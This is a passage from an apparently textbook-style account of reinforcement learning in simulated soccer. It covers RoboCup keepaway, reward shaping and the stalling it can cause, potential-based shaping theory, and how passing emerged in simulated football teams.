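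*Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway* (Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann, 2005) gives the fullest account of these experiments, which began in 2001 and used the soccer simulator from RoboCup, an international robot-soccer competition. Each episode starts with the takers in one corner of a square, each keeper in one of the other three, and the ball next to a keeper. It ends when a taker has had the ball for a set time or the ball leaves the square. A supervising program then resets the players and returns the ball to the keepers, so the keepers cannot delay the next episode as the Pong agents delayed the serve.

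### Programmed skills and learned choices

The simulator accepts simple commands every tenth of a second, such as turning by a given angle, or dashing or kicking with a given power. The keepers choose among ready-made skills instead of learning to use these commands. Stone and colleagues adapted the skills from CMUnited-99, an earlier RoboCup team.

| Part of the play | Origin |
|---|---|
| Intercepting a loose ball | programmed |
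| Deciding which keeper goes for it | programmed |
| Moving into open space to receive a pass | programmed |
| Shielding the ball while holding it | programmed |
| Aiming and kicking a pass | programmed |
| The takers' play | programmed |
| When to hold and when to pass | learned |
| Which team-mate to pass to | learned |

Only the keeper with the ball chooses what to do. It can hold the ball, pass to the nearer team-mate or pass to the farther one. A keeper without the ball follows a fixed rule. It goes for a loose ball if it can reach it before its team-mates, and otherwise moves to where it can receive a pass.

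Holding lasts one time step, a tenth of a second, and then the keeper chooses again. To hold the ball for two seconds, it must choose to hold twenty times in a row. A pass takes much longer than a single hold, because the keeper first moves the ball into position with a series of small kicks, and the ball then has to travel. The keepers have passing as an option from the start and can learn when to use it.

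### How a keeper learns

The keeper with the ball bases its choice on 13 numbers:

- the distance of each of the five players from the centre of the square (5 numbers)
- its own distance from each of the other four players (4)
- the distance from each team-mate to the taker nearest to that team-mate (2)
- for each team-mate, the smallest angle between the line of the pass and the direction of a taker (2)

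A table of Q-values would be too large here, as it was in Pong, so the keepers use tile coding. It divides the range of each of the 13 numbers describing a situation into intervals, or tiles, about 3 metres wide for distances and 10 degrees wide for angles. It does this 32 times for each number, shifting the boundaries by 1/32 of a tile each time, so any situation falls into 13 × 32 = 416 tiles. Each tile has a learned weight for each action, and the Q-value of an action is the sum of its weights in those 416 tiles.

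The more tiles two situations share, the more of what a keeper learns in one carries over to the other. Two situations that differ only in that a taker is 5.0 metres away in one and 5.3 in the other share about 29 of the 32 tiles for that distance, so the learning largely carries over. If the distances differ by more than 3 metres, they share none of those 32. Because the method only adds up the contributions of the 13 numbers, it cannot represent, for example, that a narrow passing angle matters more when a taker is close.

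The keepers adjust the weights with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. In its simplest form, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the number of time steps since the last decision, and a′ is the action the keeper has chosen in the new situation s′. Q-learning would use the highest Q-value in s′ instead. Sarsa's estimates therefore include the possession time lost to the keeper's own random moves (1% of its choices), which the Pong agents' estimates left out. There is no discount factor because every episode ends, so the Q-value estimates how much longer the team will keep the ball.

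Suppose a keeper values a certain pass at 8 seconds. The pass takes 1 second to arrive, and the keeper values the new situation, with a team-mate on the ball, at 9 seconds. The new estimate for the pass is therefore 1 + 9 = 10 seconds. Stone and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.125, so the old estimate rises by an eighth of the difference, to 8.25 seconds. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how much of each correction also goes to earlier decisions. They set it to 0 because its value made little difference in informal trials.

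Each keeper learns alone from its own view of the game, and the simulator's rules prevent the keepers from pooling what they have learned. As in Pong, each agent's partners keep changing as they learn. Kuhlmann and Stone, in *Progress in Learning 3 vs. 2 Keepaway*, measured how much this slows learning by letting one, two or all three keepers learn while the others followed policies from earlier training. A single learner reached its best play much sooner than two or three did, but two learned no faster than three. All the teams ended up playing about equally well. With only three runs of each kind, the evidence that one keeper learns faster than several is stronger than the evidence that two and three learn at the same speed.

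### Why the keepers do not hold forever

According to UT Austin's project page *Learning to Play Keepaway*, one keeper can keep the ball from a single taker indefinitely, because the programmed holding skill keeps the ball as far from opponents as it can. Keepers rewarded for possession would therefore have no reason to pass if only one taker went for the ball, so both takers always run to it.

Two takers can close in from different sides. If the keepers never pass, they lose the ball after 4.8 seconds on average, part of which the takers spend running over from their corner. When the takers charge the ball, they leave the keeper's two team-mates unmarked. But the longer the keeper waits, the more likely the takers are to block its pass.

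In an invented example, a keeper's pass takes one second whether or not it succeeds, and after a successful pass the team keeps the ball for another ten seconds. If p is the chance of success, passing now gives an expected 1 + 10p seconds of possession. Holding for a second and then passing gives 2 + 10p′, where p′ is the chance of success after the hold. Holding first is better as long as it lowers the chance of success by less than ten percentage points.

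| Takers | Chance of success now | Chance a second later | Value of passing now | Value of holding first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far away | 90% | 88% | 10.0 s | 10.8 s |
| Close | 85% | 50% | 9.5 s | 7.0 s |

The right moment to pass also depends on the team's skill. If the team kept the ball for only three seconds after a successful pass, waiting would be better unless it lowered the pass's chance of success by more than 33 percentage points. Keepers should therefore pass earlier as their team-mates improve. The published curves show only how long the team kept the ball, so we can't tell from them whether keepers do this.

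### When discounting made the keepers hold

In an early experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning for 3 vs. 2 Keepaway*, Stone, Sutton and Singh gave the keepers a reward of −1 for losing the ball and 0 otherwise. The keepers always held the ball when the discount factor γ was 0.9, but at 0.99 they learned to pass and kept possession much longer than any hand-written policy. Stone, Sutton and Singh suggest that at 0.9 the benefits of passing were too far in the future.

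Suppose the takers in the earlier example are so close that the keeper will lose the ball in two seconds if it holds on, and that a pass now has a 60% chance of success. As before, a failed pass loses the ball after one second, and a successful one keeps it for a total of eleven seconds.

| Reward | Hold until the ball is lost | Pass now |
|---|---|---|
| Time in possession, no discounting | 2.0 s | 7.0 s |
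| −1 for the loss, γ = 0.99 | −0.82 | −0.56 |
| −1 for the loss, γ = 0.9 | −0.12 | −0.14 |

At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty shrinks to about a third of its size for every second of delay. If the keeper holds the ball and loses it two seconds later, the penalty counts for only 0.12, so even a perfect pass can't improve the result by more than that. A failed pass loses the ball sooner, when the penalty counts for 0.35. The keeper does better to hold, even though passing would more than triple its expected time in possession.

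Lack of practice at passing is an unlikely explanation. Every estimate started at 0, which is higher than any true value when the only reward is a penalty, so actions the keepers had not tried looked attractive. But the paper reports the result for γ = 0.9 in one sentence, without figures or the number of runs. It is also the only result in these keepaway experiments where changing how the agents valued rewards clearly changed how they played. The later experiments all used undiscounted time in possession and varied the field, the teams and what the keepers could see.

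### How long the learned keepers kept the ball

Stone and colleagues compared the learned policies with three fixed ones that used the same skills. One always held the ball, one chose at random and one followed hand-written rules. In the first experiments, the players could see in all directions without error. Later, they saw only a 90-degree cone, with errors that grew with distance.

| Policy | Full, exact vision | Narrow, noisy vision |
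|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 4.8 s | 4.9 s |
| Random | 5.5 s | 6.1 s |
| Hand-coded | 5.6 s | 9.6 s |
| Learned | about 15 s | 9.6 to 11.1 s |

A random keeper almost always passes within a few tenths of a second, because it has a two-in-three chance of passing every tenth. Keepers that pass this quickly and keepers that never pass both lose the ball after about five seconds. With full vision, the learned keepers kept the ball nearly three times as long using the same skills, so their advantage must come from choosing better when to pass and to whom.

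The two figures for hand-coded policies come from different rules. The earlier policy held the ball until a taker came within 10 metres, then passed if a team-mate was better placed and the pass looked likely to succeed. For the later one, a student wrote a formula that scores each team-mate by its distance from the nearest taker and by how clear the passing line is. The keeper passes if the best score is above a threshold. With the student's first guesses for the threshold and the weighting, this policy kept the ball for 8.2 seconds. After the student tried about 30 combinations, it reached 9.6 seconds, about as good as the weakest of the six learned policies.

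Learning did only slightly better than a simple rule that a person had tuned carefully. Stone and colleagues call this disappointing in one respect but promising in another, since the keepers needed no tuning by hand. The reward therefore produced play of about the same quality as a person could have written.

The keepers learned quickly. With narrow vision, their performance levelled off after about 25 hours of simulated time, or 900,000 time steps, less than a tenth as many as the Pong agents had. The keepers did not have to learn to kick, run or find the ball in an image, and using Sarsa also helped. In the same game, Q-learning took 40 to 50 hours to level off, compared with 15 to 20 for Sarsa, and its results varied more, although its best policies were about as good.

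Larger teams took longer to train. Performance levelled off after roughly 15 hours for three keepers against two takers, 30 for four against three, and 70 for five against four, estimated by eye from the learning curves. UT Austin reports that four trained keepers kept the ball from three takers for an average of 10.2 seconds on a 25-metre field, compared with 6.3 for random play. Five trained keepers kept it from four takers for an average of 12.3 seconds, about 4 seconds longer than random ones. With more than two takers, only the two nearest charge the ball, and the others try to block passes.

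### Smaller and larger fields

On a small field, the takers arrive sooner and the keepers have less room to pass. Stone and colleagues trained six teams on each of five field sizes, with narrow vision, and compared them with the tuned hand-coded policy:

| Field | Hand-coded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 m | 19.8 s | 18.2 ± 1.1 s |
| 25 × 25 m | 15.4 s | 14.8 ± 0.3 s |
| 20 × 20 m | 9.6 s | 10.4 ± 0.4 s |
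| 15 × 15 m | 6.1 s | 7.4 ± 0.9 s |
| 10 × 10 m | 2.7 s | 3.7 ± 0.4 s |

The learned keepers did better than the hand-coded ones on the three smaller fields but worse on the two larger ones. Stone and colleagues suggest that a large field has an obvious solution, which is to wait until the takers are fairly close and then pass to whichever team-mate they have left open. A person can code this strategy by hand, but the learning method has no bias toward simple, regular policies.

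Another possible explanation is that the keepers on the largest field needed more training. Keepers learn most about their mistakes when they lose the ball, which happens about 200 times an hour when episodes last 18 seconds and almost 1,000 times an hour when they last 3.7. If training lasted equally long on every field, the keepers on the largest had far fewer losses to learn from, and more training might have closed the gap. The comparison on small fields is also somewhat unfair to the hand-coded policy, because its settings seem to come from the 20-metre field, whereas the keepers trained afresh on each size.

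Stone and colleagues describe how holding changed with field size, though they do not count how often the keepers held the ball. On small fields, the hand-coded keepers passed too often and missed passes, while the learned keepers held the ball for longer. A learned keeper with the ball tended to wait until the takers had almost reached it from both sides, then turned quickly and passed to the opposite side of the field, where both team-mates stood close together. If the intended receiver missed the ball, the other had a good chance of reaching it before a taker did.

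Only part of this pattern is learned. The team-mates do not choose where to stand, so their closeness must come from the programmed skill that moves them into open space. But that skill responds to where the takers are, and the keeper with the ball draws both takers towards itself by waiting. Its learned timing therefore creates the situation in which the programmed movement works well. Nobody programmed this combination or rewarded it directly.

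Counts of holds are hard to interpret because the time steps are short. A keeper that holds for one second before each pass chooses to hold in ten of its eleven decisions, and one that holds for two seconds does so in twenty of twenty-one. The time between receiving the ball and passing it would be a clearer measure. Some holds are also compulsory when keepers have narrow vision. If a keeper lacks reliable information about where its team-mates are, its program makes it hold the ball and look around, and the learning method ignores these steps.

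The keepers' timing suited the field they had trained on. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning toward RoboCup Soccer*, Stone and Sutton (2001) tested trained keepers with full vision on fields of other sizes. Keepers trained on a 15-metre field kept the ball for 11.0 seconds there but only 7.2 seconds on a 25-metre field, even though larger fields are easier for every fixed policy. On the 25-metre field, the hand-coded policy of the time kept the ball for 8.0 seconds, and keepers trained there kept it for 15.0. Tile coding may partly explain the drop, because many distances on the larger field never occur on the smaller one, so the keepers would have had no learned weights for them.

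### How dependable the results are

The evidence that these rewards and skills lead to longer possession is much stronger than the evidence from single pairs in Pong. In *Keepaway Soccer*, Stone, Kuhlmann and colleagues rebuilt the game as a public benchmark, with ready-made players to which other researchers could add their own learning methods. In 24 runs with tile coding, the keepers kept the ball for an average of 15.69 seconds, with a spread of 2.81 between runs. With small neural networks instead of tiles, they averaged only 10.13 seconds over 20 runs, but the results varied much less. The group had not tuned the networks, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

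How much learned policies improve on hand-written ones is less certain. The benchmark paper gives 8.3 seconds for its simple hand-coded policy, about half the learned figure. UT Austin's page later replaced that policy with a tuned one, which it lists at 13.3 seconds. If the two versions of the software are comparable, most of the learned policy's advantage disappears.

The choice of the 13 numbers also mattered, though not in every detail. Kuhlmann and Stone found that keepers learned just as well from only the five numbers that the hand-coded policy uses. Adding two more angles did no harm. But when they added two random numbers, some teams learned normally and others played very badly throughout. The keepers could handle redundant information but could not reliably handle irrelevant information, so their success was partly due to the people who chose what they observed.

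### Learning takers and learned skills

The takers described so far followed fixed rules. Stone and Sutton also trained takers, penalizing them for every time step the keepers kept the ball. These takers learned when to charge and when to block a pass. The best of them did about as well as the hand-coded takers and better than takers that all charge. The hand-coded and all-charge policies are identical when there are only two takers, so the comparison must come from games with more. Stone and Sutton planned to train keepers and takers against each other in turn, but had not yet done so. That would be a harder test, because takers that learned to expect a late pass could leave one player near the ball and send another to intercept.

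Other groups let agents learn more of the game. According to Stone and colleagues, Martin Riedmiller's group in Karlsruhe trained agents to kick, intercept and dribble, and trained two attackers to cooperate in front of goal. Shimon Whiteson and Peter Stone evolved neural networks for keepaway in a simpler simulator, where the keepers learned basic skills as well as higher-level ones under a hand-coded decision tree. Whiteson and Stone scored the keepers by completed passes instead of time. This gives a keeper a reason to pass even when it could safely hold the ball, so their play is not directly comparable with that of keepers scored by time.

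In *Keepaway Soccer* (2002), Stone and Sutton proposed the game as a test for learning methods. They suggested that keepers should next learn where to move, and eventually learn to play with the simulator's basic commands. The reward would then shape much more of the play, but endless holding could become a problem again. Two charging takers are enough to make a keeper that stands still give up the ball, but a keeper that learned to run with it might escape them and again have little reason to pass.

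## Rewards for touching the ball and the stalling they cause

In keepaway, agents are rewarded for possession, which is also the aim of the game. In ordinary soccer the aim is to score, but agents that start by moving at random almost never do, so a reward for goals alone gives them very little to learn from. Designers often add a shaping reward for something that usually comes before a goal, such as touching the ball. In the best-known case, an agent with such a reward learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could.

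### Where the story comes from

Ng, Harada and Russell told this story in a 1999 paper on reward shaping and credited it to David Andre and Astro Teller, who entered a team in the simulator league of RoboCup-98. Andre and Teller's own paper on the team, *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), does not mention an agent that kept touching the ball, so the story is a second-hand account. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the same behaviour only as a possibility.

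The scoring rules in Andre and Teller's paper would have made endless touching a poor strategy. The pair used genetic programming, which scores a population of programs, then mutates and recombines the better ones. Each goal was worth a whole point, but getting near the ball could add at most a thousandth of a point to a team's score, and kicking it at most a hundredth, however often the players kicked. A team also had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds before it could play any opponent.

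According to a longer manuscript of *Evolving Team Darwin United*, a player got credit for a kick only if the ball rolled just out of kicking range. Andre and Teller might have added this rule after watching an agent tap the ball on the spot, but they do not say so.

A similar case is better documented because the experimenters, Randløv and Alstrøm, reported it themselves in 1998. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. They rewarded an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing nothing when it headed away.

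### When touching pays more than scoring

Suppose a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, each touch is worth 0.01, and γ is 0.99. An agent that touches the ball at every time step forever receives

0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1

An agent that stays where it is and keeps touching the ball gets as much total discounted reward as it would from scoring immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal 50 steps away is worth only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 of an immediate one, so an agent that would get no touches on the way gets more reward by staying.

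An agent that dribbles can keep collecting the touch reward. If it touches the ball on each of the 50 steps before it scores, the touches add 0.39 and its total is exactly 1, the same as for stalling, so it has no reason to prefer scoring. But a shot takes the ball out of reach. If the ball travels on its own for the last 20 of the 50 steps, the total falls to 0.87, and stalling is better. A player who passes also loses touch rewards, unless they go to the whole team. A reward meant to get players to the ball can therefore discourage them from passing or shooting once they have it.

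In keepaway, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 turned keepers that always held the ball into keepers that passed. Changing γ does not help here:

| γ | Touching forever | Goal 50 steps away, no touches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 10.00 | 0.95 |

Raising γ increases the value of the distant goal, but it also increases the value of the endless series of touches. At 0.01 per touch, no value of γ makes the goal worth more than the touches. For the goal to be worth more, the touch reward would have to be below about 0.007, and even then γ would have to be near 0.98.

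A smaller reward is safer but may not teach the agent much. At γ = 0.99, if a beginner scores in only one of ten attempts from 50 steps away, trying to score is worthwhile only if the touch reward is below 0.0006. Errors in the agent's Q-values could easily hide a reward that small.

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained robots with a much safer ratio between the reward for a goal and the reward for approaching the ball. In one-against-one games, scoring a goal added 1,000 to the reward and conceding one subtracted 1,000, while moving towards the ball added 0.05 times the robot's speed at each time step. If the speed is in metres per second, a robot approaching the ball at 1 metre per second would need 20,000 time steps to earn as much as one goal, compared with 100 touches in the example above. Rewarding speed towards the ball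 also helps because a robot standing next to the ball earns nothing.

### Charging for lost progress

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of shaping that needs no such balancing. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher the more promising the situation looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

It gains when its situation improves and pays when its situation gets worse.

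Take three situations: the agent is far from the ball (Φ = 0), near it (Φ = 0.5) or touching it (Φ = 1). The agent approaches the ball, touches it and goes away again, with γ = 0.99:

| Move | Extra reward | Weight from discounting | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far to near | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495 | 1 | 0.4950 |
| Near to touching | 0.99 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.490 | 0.99 | 0.4851 |
| Touching to far | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.9801 | −0.9801 |
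| Whole loop | | | 0 |

The agent gains nothing by going round the loop repeatedly or by staying in contact with the ball. Each step of contact gives 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01, which over an endless stay adds up to a discounted total of −1, the same as the penalty for leaving at once.

The same cancellation occurs on any path. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that the potentials of the intermediate situations drop out of the sum, so over T time steps only γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation) remains. In a long game the first term shrinks towards zero, so the shaping changes the agent's total by the same amount whatever the agent does.

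Klassen illustrates the fix with an agent on a path to a goal, without discounting. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. The agent can then gain 1 point by stepping forward and back, and can repeat this without limit, but it gets the goal reward only once. With potentials, a step back also takes away the 3 added points, so it loses 4 in total. Stepping forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

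### What the theorem guarantees for one agent

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the same policies are optimal with or without potential-based shaping. Because the potentials cancel, shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action with the highest Q-value stays the same. Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of any policy by this amount, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

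The cancellation depends on using the same γ in the extra reward as in learning. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used γ = 1 in the shaping and 0.95 in the learning algorithm for most of its experiments. In the three-situation example, those settings would give an agent 0.5 for getting near the ball and another 0.475, after discounting, for touching it. The agent could then stay there without penalty and keep the total bonus of 0.975. *SAT-MARL* reports that the mismatch made a negligible difference in practice, and points out that deep Q-networks have no proof of optimality anyway. That is reassuring for its own tasks, but a ball game in which agents can safely stand by the ball would be a harder test.

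A time limit can cause a similar problem. If play stops after 100 steps and γ is 0.99, an agent touching the ball at that moment keeps a bonus of 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 1 = 0.37 that an agent far from the ball does not get. Setting the potential to 0 when the match ends removes this bonus. For the undiscounted case, Klassen's statement of the theorem also requires a potential of 0 in the final state.

The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns. A poor potential can mislead the agent for a long time, and even a good one cannot make a bad learning method find the best policy. The ideal potential would be the true value of each situation under the best play, because any mistake would then lower the agent's expected total on the next step. A designer who knew those values would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an informed guess.

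*Reinforcement Learning* describes potential-based shaping, for an agent that stores its Q-values in a table, as equivalent to using the potentials as the initial estimates. The designer supplies a first guess at which situations are good, and the agent corrects it through experience. A touch reward is different because the agent keeps receiving it however much it learns.

### Several agents and several equilibria

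With several learners, there is often no single best policy, because each agent's best play depends on the others. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the single-agent proofs to this case. They showed that shaping does not change the equilibria, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Agents may still reach a different equilibrium, because shaping changes which actions they try first, and what one agent tries affects what the others learn.

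In Pong, for example, two cooperating paddles can pass the ball along the upper edge or the lower one. If a designer gives both agents a shaping potential that is higher when the paddles are near the bottom, both edges remain workable, but the pair should be more likely to settle at the bottom. Shaping that helps agents find a convention may be useful even if it doesn't make any convention more valuable.

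The choice of potential matters more when one equilibrium is better than another. At ρ = −0.5, the payoffs in Pong resemble a Stag Hunt, in which agents can settle into a long rally or into attacking each other. A potential that rates a flat ball more highly than a steep one might lead them to the rally. At ρ = 0.5, an agent gains by attacking a partner that cooperates, so no potential can make the endless rally an equilibrium. That requires changing the game itself, such as by lowering ρ or giving each agent the sum of both rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* stresses the difference between adding a potential and changing the game. Summing the rewards in a Prisoner's Dilemma makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium, and researchers should report this as a different problem, not as a faster way to solve the original one.

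*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a converse: if an extra reward does not have the potential-based form, it may change the equilibria of some game. A touch reward may still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged, but the designer has to check. A potential-based reward is safe in every game, as long as the agents reach an equilibrium.

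Even with potential-based shaping, the agents may settle on a bad equilibrium. *SAT-MARL* notes that this shaping can raise or lower a group's performance, depending on the task and on the designer's guess at a useful potential. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) reports that it can greatly shorten learning and improve the final joint policy, and extends the guarantees to potentials that change during training. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* applied the method to keepaway, with potentials that encouraged keepers to stay a minimum distance apart or to take on specific roles. In the long run, these keepers can still increase their return only by keeping possession longer.

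More recent work uses a program to design the shaping. *ARMS* (2026) compares such a method with potential-based shaping and with no shaping on multi-agent tasks in which rewards are rare. It reports better results for the automated method and evidence that more exploration keeps agents from settling too early on poor play. Preserving the equilibria does not solve that problem, because a team may still never find a good one.

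### A hand-made reward table for grid soccer

Balachandar, Dieter and Ramachandran (2019), in *Collaboration of AI Agents via Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed their rewards by hand to discourage conceding goals, losing the ball and stalling. Two teams of three play on a grid of 10 by 18 squares. At each time step, a player can stay still, move to a neighbouring square or pass to a team-mate. A player scores by carrying the ball into the goal. An opponent can take the ball by running into a player moving with it or by standing in the path of a pass, but cannot take it from a player who stands still.

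That last rule makes holding completely safe, so a team that earned nothing for time could keep the ball forever. The reward table puts a price on it:

| Result of a time step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Own team scores | 50 |
| Opponents score | −50 |
| Own team steals the ball | 10 |
| Own team loses the ball | −10 |
| Hold | −1 |
| Successful pass | −1 |
| Move | −2 |

At γ = 0.99, the total penalty for holding the ball forever is 100, twice the penalty for conceding a goal immediately, so the team has a strong reason to attack. At γ = 0.9, the total is only 10, the same as the penalty for losing the ball once. A team that expected to lose the ball and then concede would do better to hold it. The stalling penalty therefore works only if the agents give enough weight to future rewards.

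The rewards for winning and losing the ball are safer than a touch reward. They act much like a potential of 10 for having possession, because a team that gives the ball away and wins it back loses 10 and then gains 10. If the penalty for losing the ball were only 5, a team might gain reward by losing the ball on purpose whenever it could quickly win it back.

The table also favours passing forward over running. Suppose a player has the ball 12 squares from the goal and a team-mate stands 3 squares from it. Ignoring discounting, and assuming that each player pays for its own actions, the two options compare as follows:

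| | Player with the ball | Team-mate near the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Run 12 squares and score | −24 + 50 = 26 | −12 + 50 = 38 |
| Pass, then team-mate runs 3 squares and scores | −4 + 50 = 46 | −7 + 50 = 43 |

In this example, players who are not running stand still and receive a penalty of 1 per step. The pass is better for both because it saves time and replaces nine moves. Passing would beat a run that was certain to succeed if more than about 64% of such passes arrived, assuming an interception brought a penalty of 10 and led to nothing worse.

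The incentive is less helpful for players without the ball. A player that stands still loses 1 point per step instead of 2 and still gets the full 50 when a team-mate scores. Running into a good position or going back to defend increases its total reward only if doing so changes the result often enough, and a player early in training has little evidence that it does.

Balachandar and colleagues trained four kinds of team on these rewards against a hand-coded opponent. When the three players learned independently, one tended to do both the attacking and the defending while the other two learned very little. We would expect this if standing still is penalized less than moving and every player is rewarded for the team's goals. It would also happen if the penalties were equal, because a player that receives a team reward has trouble learning whether its own actions earned it. Training with equal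 penalties would help to separate the two explanations.

The other three teams started from the same reward table but learned differently. Players that shared one network, and so learned from each other's experience, scored 89.5% of the goals against the hand-coded team. Players that shared a network and could also send each other simple signals reached 94.5%. A fourth method, which estimates how much each player's action contributed to the team's reward, learned quickly but produced a team that attacked and never defended. The table alone cannot explain these differences, since all four teams started from it. Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers divided the rewards, because for the team that could send signals they adjusted each player's reward according to its own Q-values. The study gives no counts of passes or holds, so it is unclear whether the successful teams passed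 as much as the table rewards them for doing.

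## Passing in simulated football

A player rewarded for touching the ball has a reason to keep it, while one rewarded for its team's goals may do better to pass. But the second player has to discover that a pass can lead to a goal several seconds later. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) studied whether agents discover this, using teams of two in a physics simulator.

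These players have no built-in pass action, unlike the keepers in keepaway. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms. It can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm strikes the ball. It chooses a new action 20 times a second. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Players pass through one another instead of colliding, and a ball that leaves the pitch returns automatically without penalty.

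### Rewards whose weights evolve

Both players on a team receive a reward when it scores and a penalty when it concedes. Players rarely score early in training, so Liu and colleagues added two shaping rewards, one for the player's speed towards the ball and one for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal.

The first reward has the same loophole as the reward for the bicycle that rode in circles, so a player could earn reward by running back and forth. The second is safer because, without discounting, it works like a potential, so a ball that goes up the pitch and comes back earns nothing overall. Neither reward includes a term for team-mates, although the second favours kicking the ball upfield.

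Each agent learns from a weighted sum:

r = α₁ × (goal scored) + α₂ × (goal conceded) + α₃ × (speed towards the ball) + α₄ × (ball's speed towards the goal)

In the fullest version of the method, each of the four parts also has its own discount factor γ, so an agent can look far ahead for goals and only a moment ahead when it runs to the ball. Liu and colleagues did not choose the weights by hand. They used population-based training, which works as follows:

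1. A population of 32 agents learns at the same time. The program draws four of them at random for each match, so team-mates and opponents keep changing.
2. Each agent has an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess, which depends only on match results.
3. At intervals, the program compares an agent with another drawn at random. If the ratings give it less than a 47% chance of winning, it takes over the other's networks. A gap of about 21 rating points is enough.
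4. For each weight, discount factor and other setting, the agent has an even chance of also taking over the other's value. The program then changes a few of the settings at random.

An agent that gives too much weight to running at the ball may collect plenty of reward, but it will lose matches, and other agents' settings and networks will replace its own. Because teams that pass win more, passing could spread through the population this way even if the weighted rewards gave each agent only a weak incentive to learn it.

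In the experiment, the reward for running towards the ball soon lost weight relative to the others, and its discount factor came to favour the immediate future. The discount factors for goals rose, so goals further in the future counted for more. The penalty for conceding shrank towards zero at first and grew again late in training, which suggests that the agents learned to score before they learned to defend.

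### From chasing the ball to long passes

The agents' play changed as the weights changed. Early in training, both team-mates ran straight at the ball and crowded around it. Later they ran at it less directly and spent more time at least 5 metres apart.

Liu and colleagues counted a pass whenever two team-mates kicked the ball in succession, and an interception whenever an opponent kicked it next. Both counts stayed flat throughout training, but passes of more than 10 metres, over 40% of the length of the test pitch, became much more common, while interceptions over that distance did not. By the end the two were equally frequent. This is better than chance, because a player has one team-mate and two opponents, so a long ball that reached one of the three at random would go to an opponent twice as often as to the team-mate.

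A second test measured how much a player's actions depend on the positions of the ball and the other players. At each step, Liu and colleagues replaced one object's position with ten alternatives and calculated how far the player's action probabilities shifted. The ball's position mattered most. From about 5 billion training steps onwards, the other players' positions mattered increasingly, and the team-mate's mattered more than either opponent's. This shows that players took account of their team-mates, though a player that only kept out of its team-mate's way would also react to its position.

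In the third, more direct test, one player has the ball, both opponents stand in front of that player in the middle of the pitch, and the team-mate is on the left or the right. After 5 billion steps, the player with the ball tried to dribble through wherever its team-mate stood. In 100 five-second episodes, the team completed no passes and the opponents made 100 interceptions with the team-mate on one side, compared with 31 passes and 90 interceptions with it on the other. After 80 billion steps, completed passes rose to 76 and 56, and interceptions fell to 24 and 27. In one example, the team-mate passed the ball straight back.

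Liu and colleagues also compared variants of the training method. Agents with shaping rewards began to beat randomly moving opponents much earlier than agents without them. When the network that estimates Q-values had a memory of the match, the agents matched a set of previously trained teams after 22 billion steps, compared with 35 billion without it. The researchers measured how well the teams played in these comparisons but not how often they passed, so it is unclear which parts of the method the passing depends on.

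### Humanoid players

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, gave the players human-like bodies with 56 joints. Agents starting from random joint movements would mostly fall over, so the group trained them in three stages:

| Stage | What the players learn | What they learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | running, turning and other basic movements | recordings of human footballers |
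| Drills | following a target, dribbling, shooting, kicking to a target | separate rewards for each drill |
| Matches | two-against-two football | goals, shaping rewards and a penalty for straying from the drill skills |

In the first stage, the group cut an hour and three quarters of motion capture into 1,245 short clips. It trained a separate policy to imitate each clip, then combined the policies into one network that turns a general movement command into movements of the body's joints. This network stayed fixed from then on. The recordings did not track the ball, and the group treated each player's movements separately, so there was no passing to imitate.

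The drills come closer to passing. In one, a player has two to six seconds to kick the ball to a distant target, which takes the physical skill a long pass requires. But the target is a fixed point, and the version of the skill carried over to matches no longer receives it as an input. Players still had to learn from matches when to kick and where to aim.

In matches, both team-mates received +1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. They also had the shaping reward for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, and a population of 16 agents evolved the weights. None of these rewards was specifically for passing. But unlike in the earlier study, only the team-mate nearer to the ball earned the reward for running towards it, which encouraged the players to spread out.

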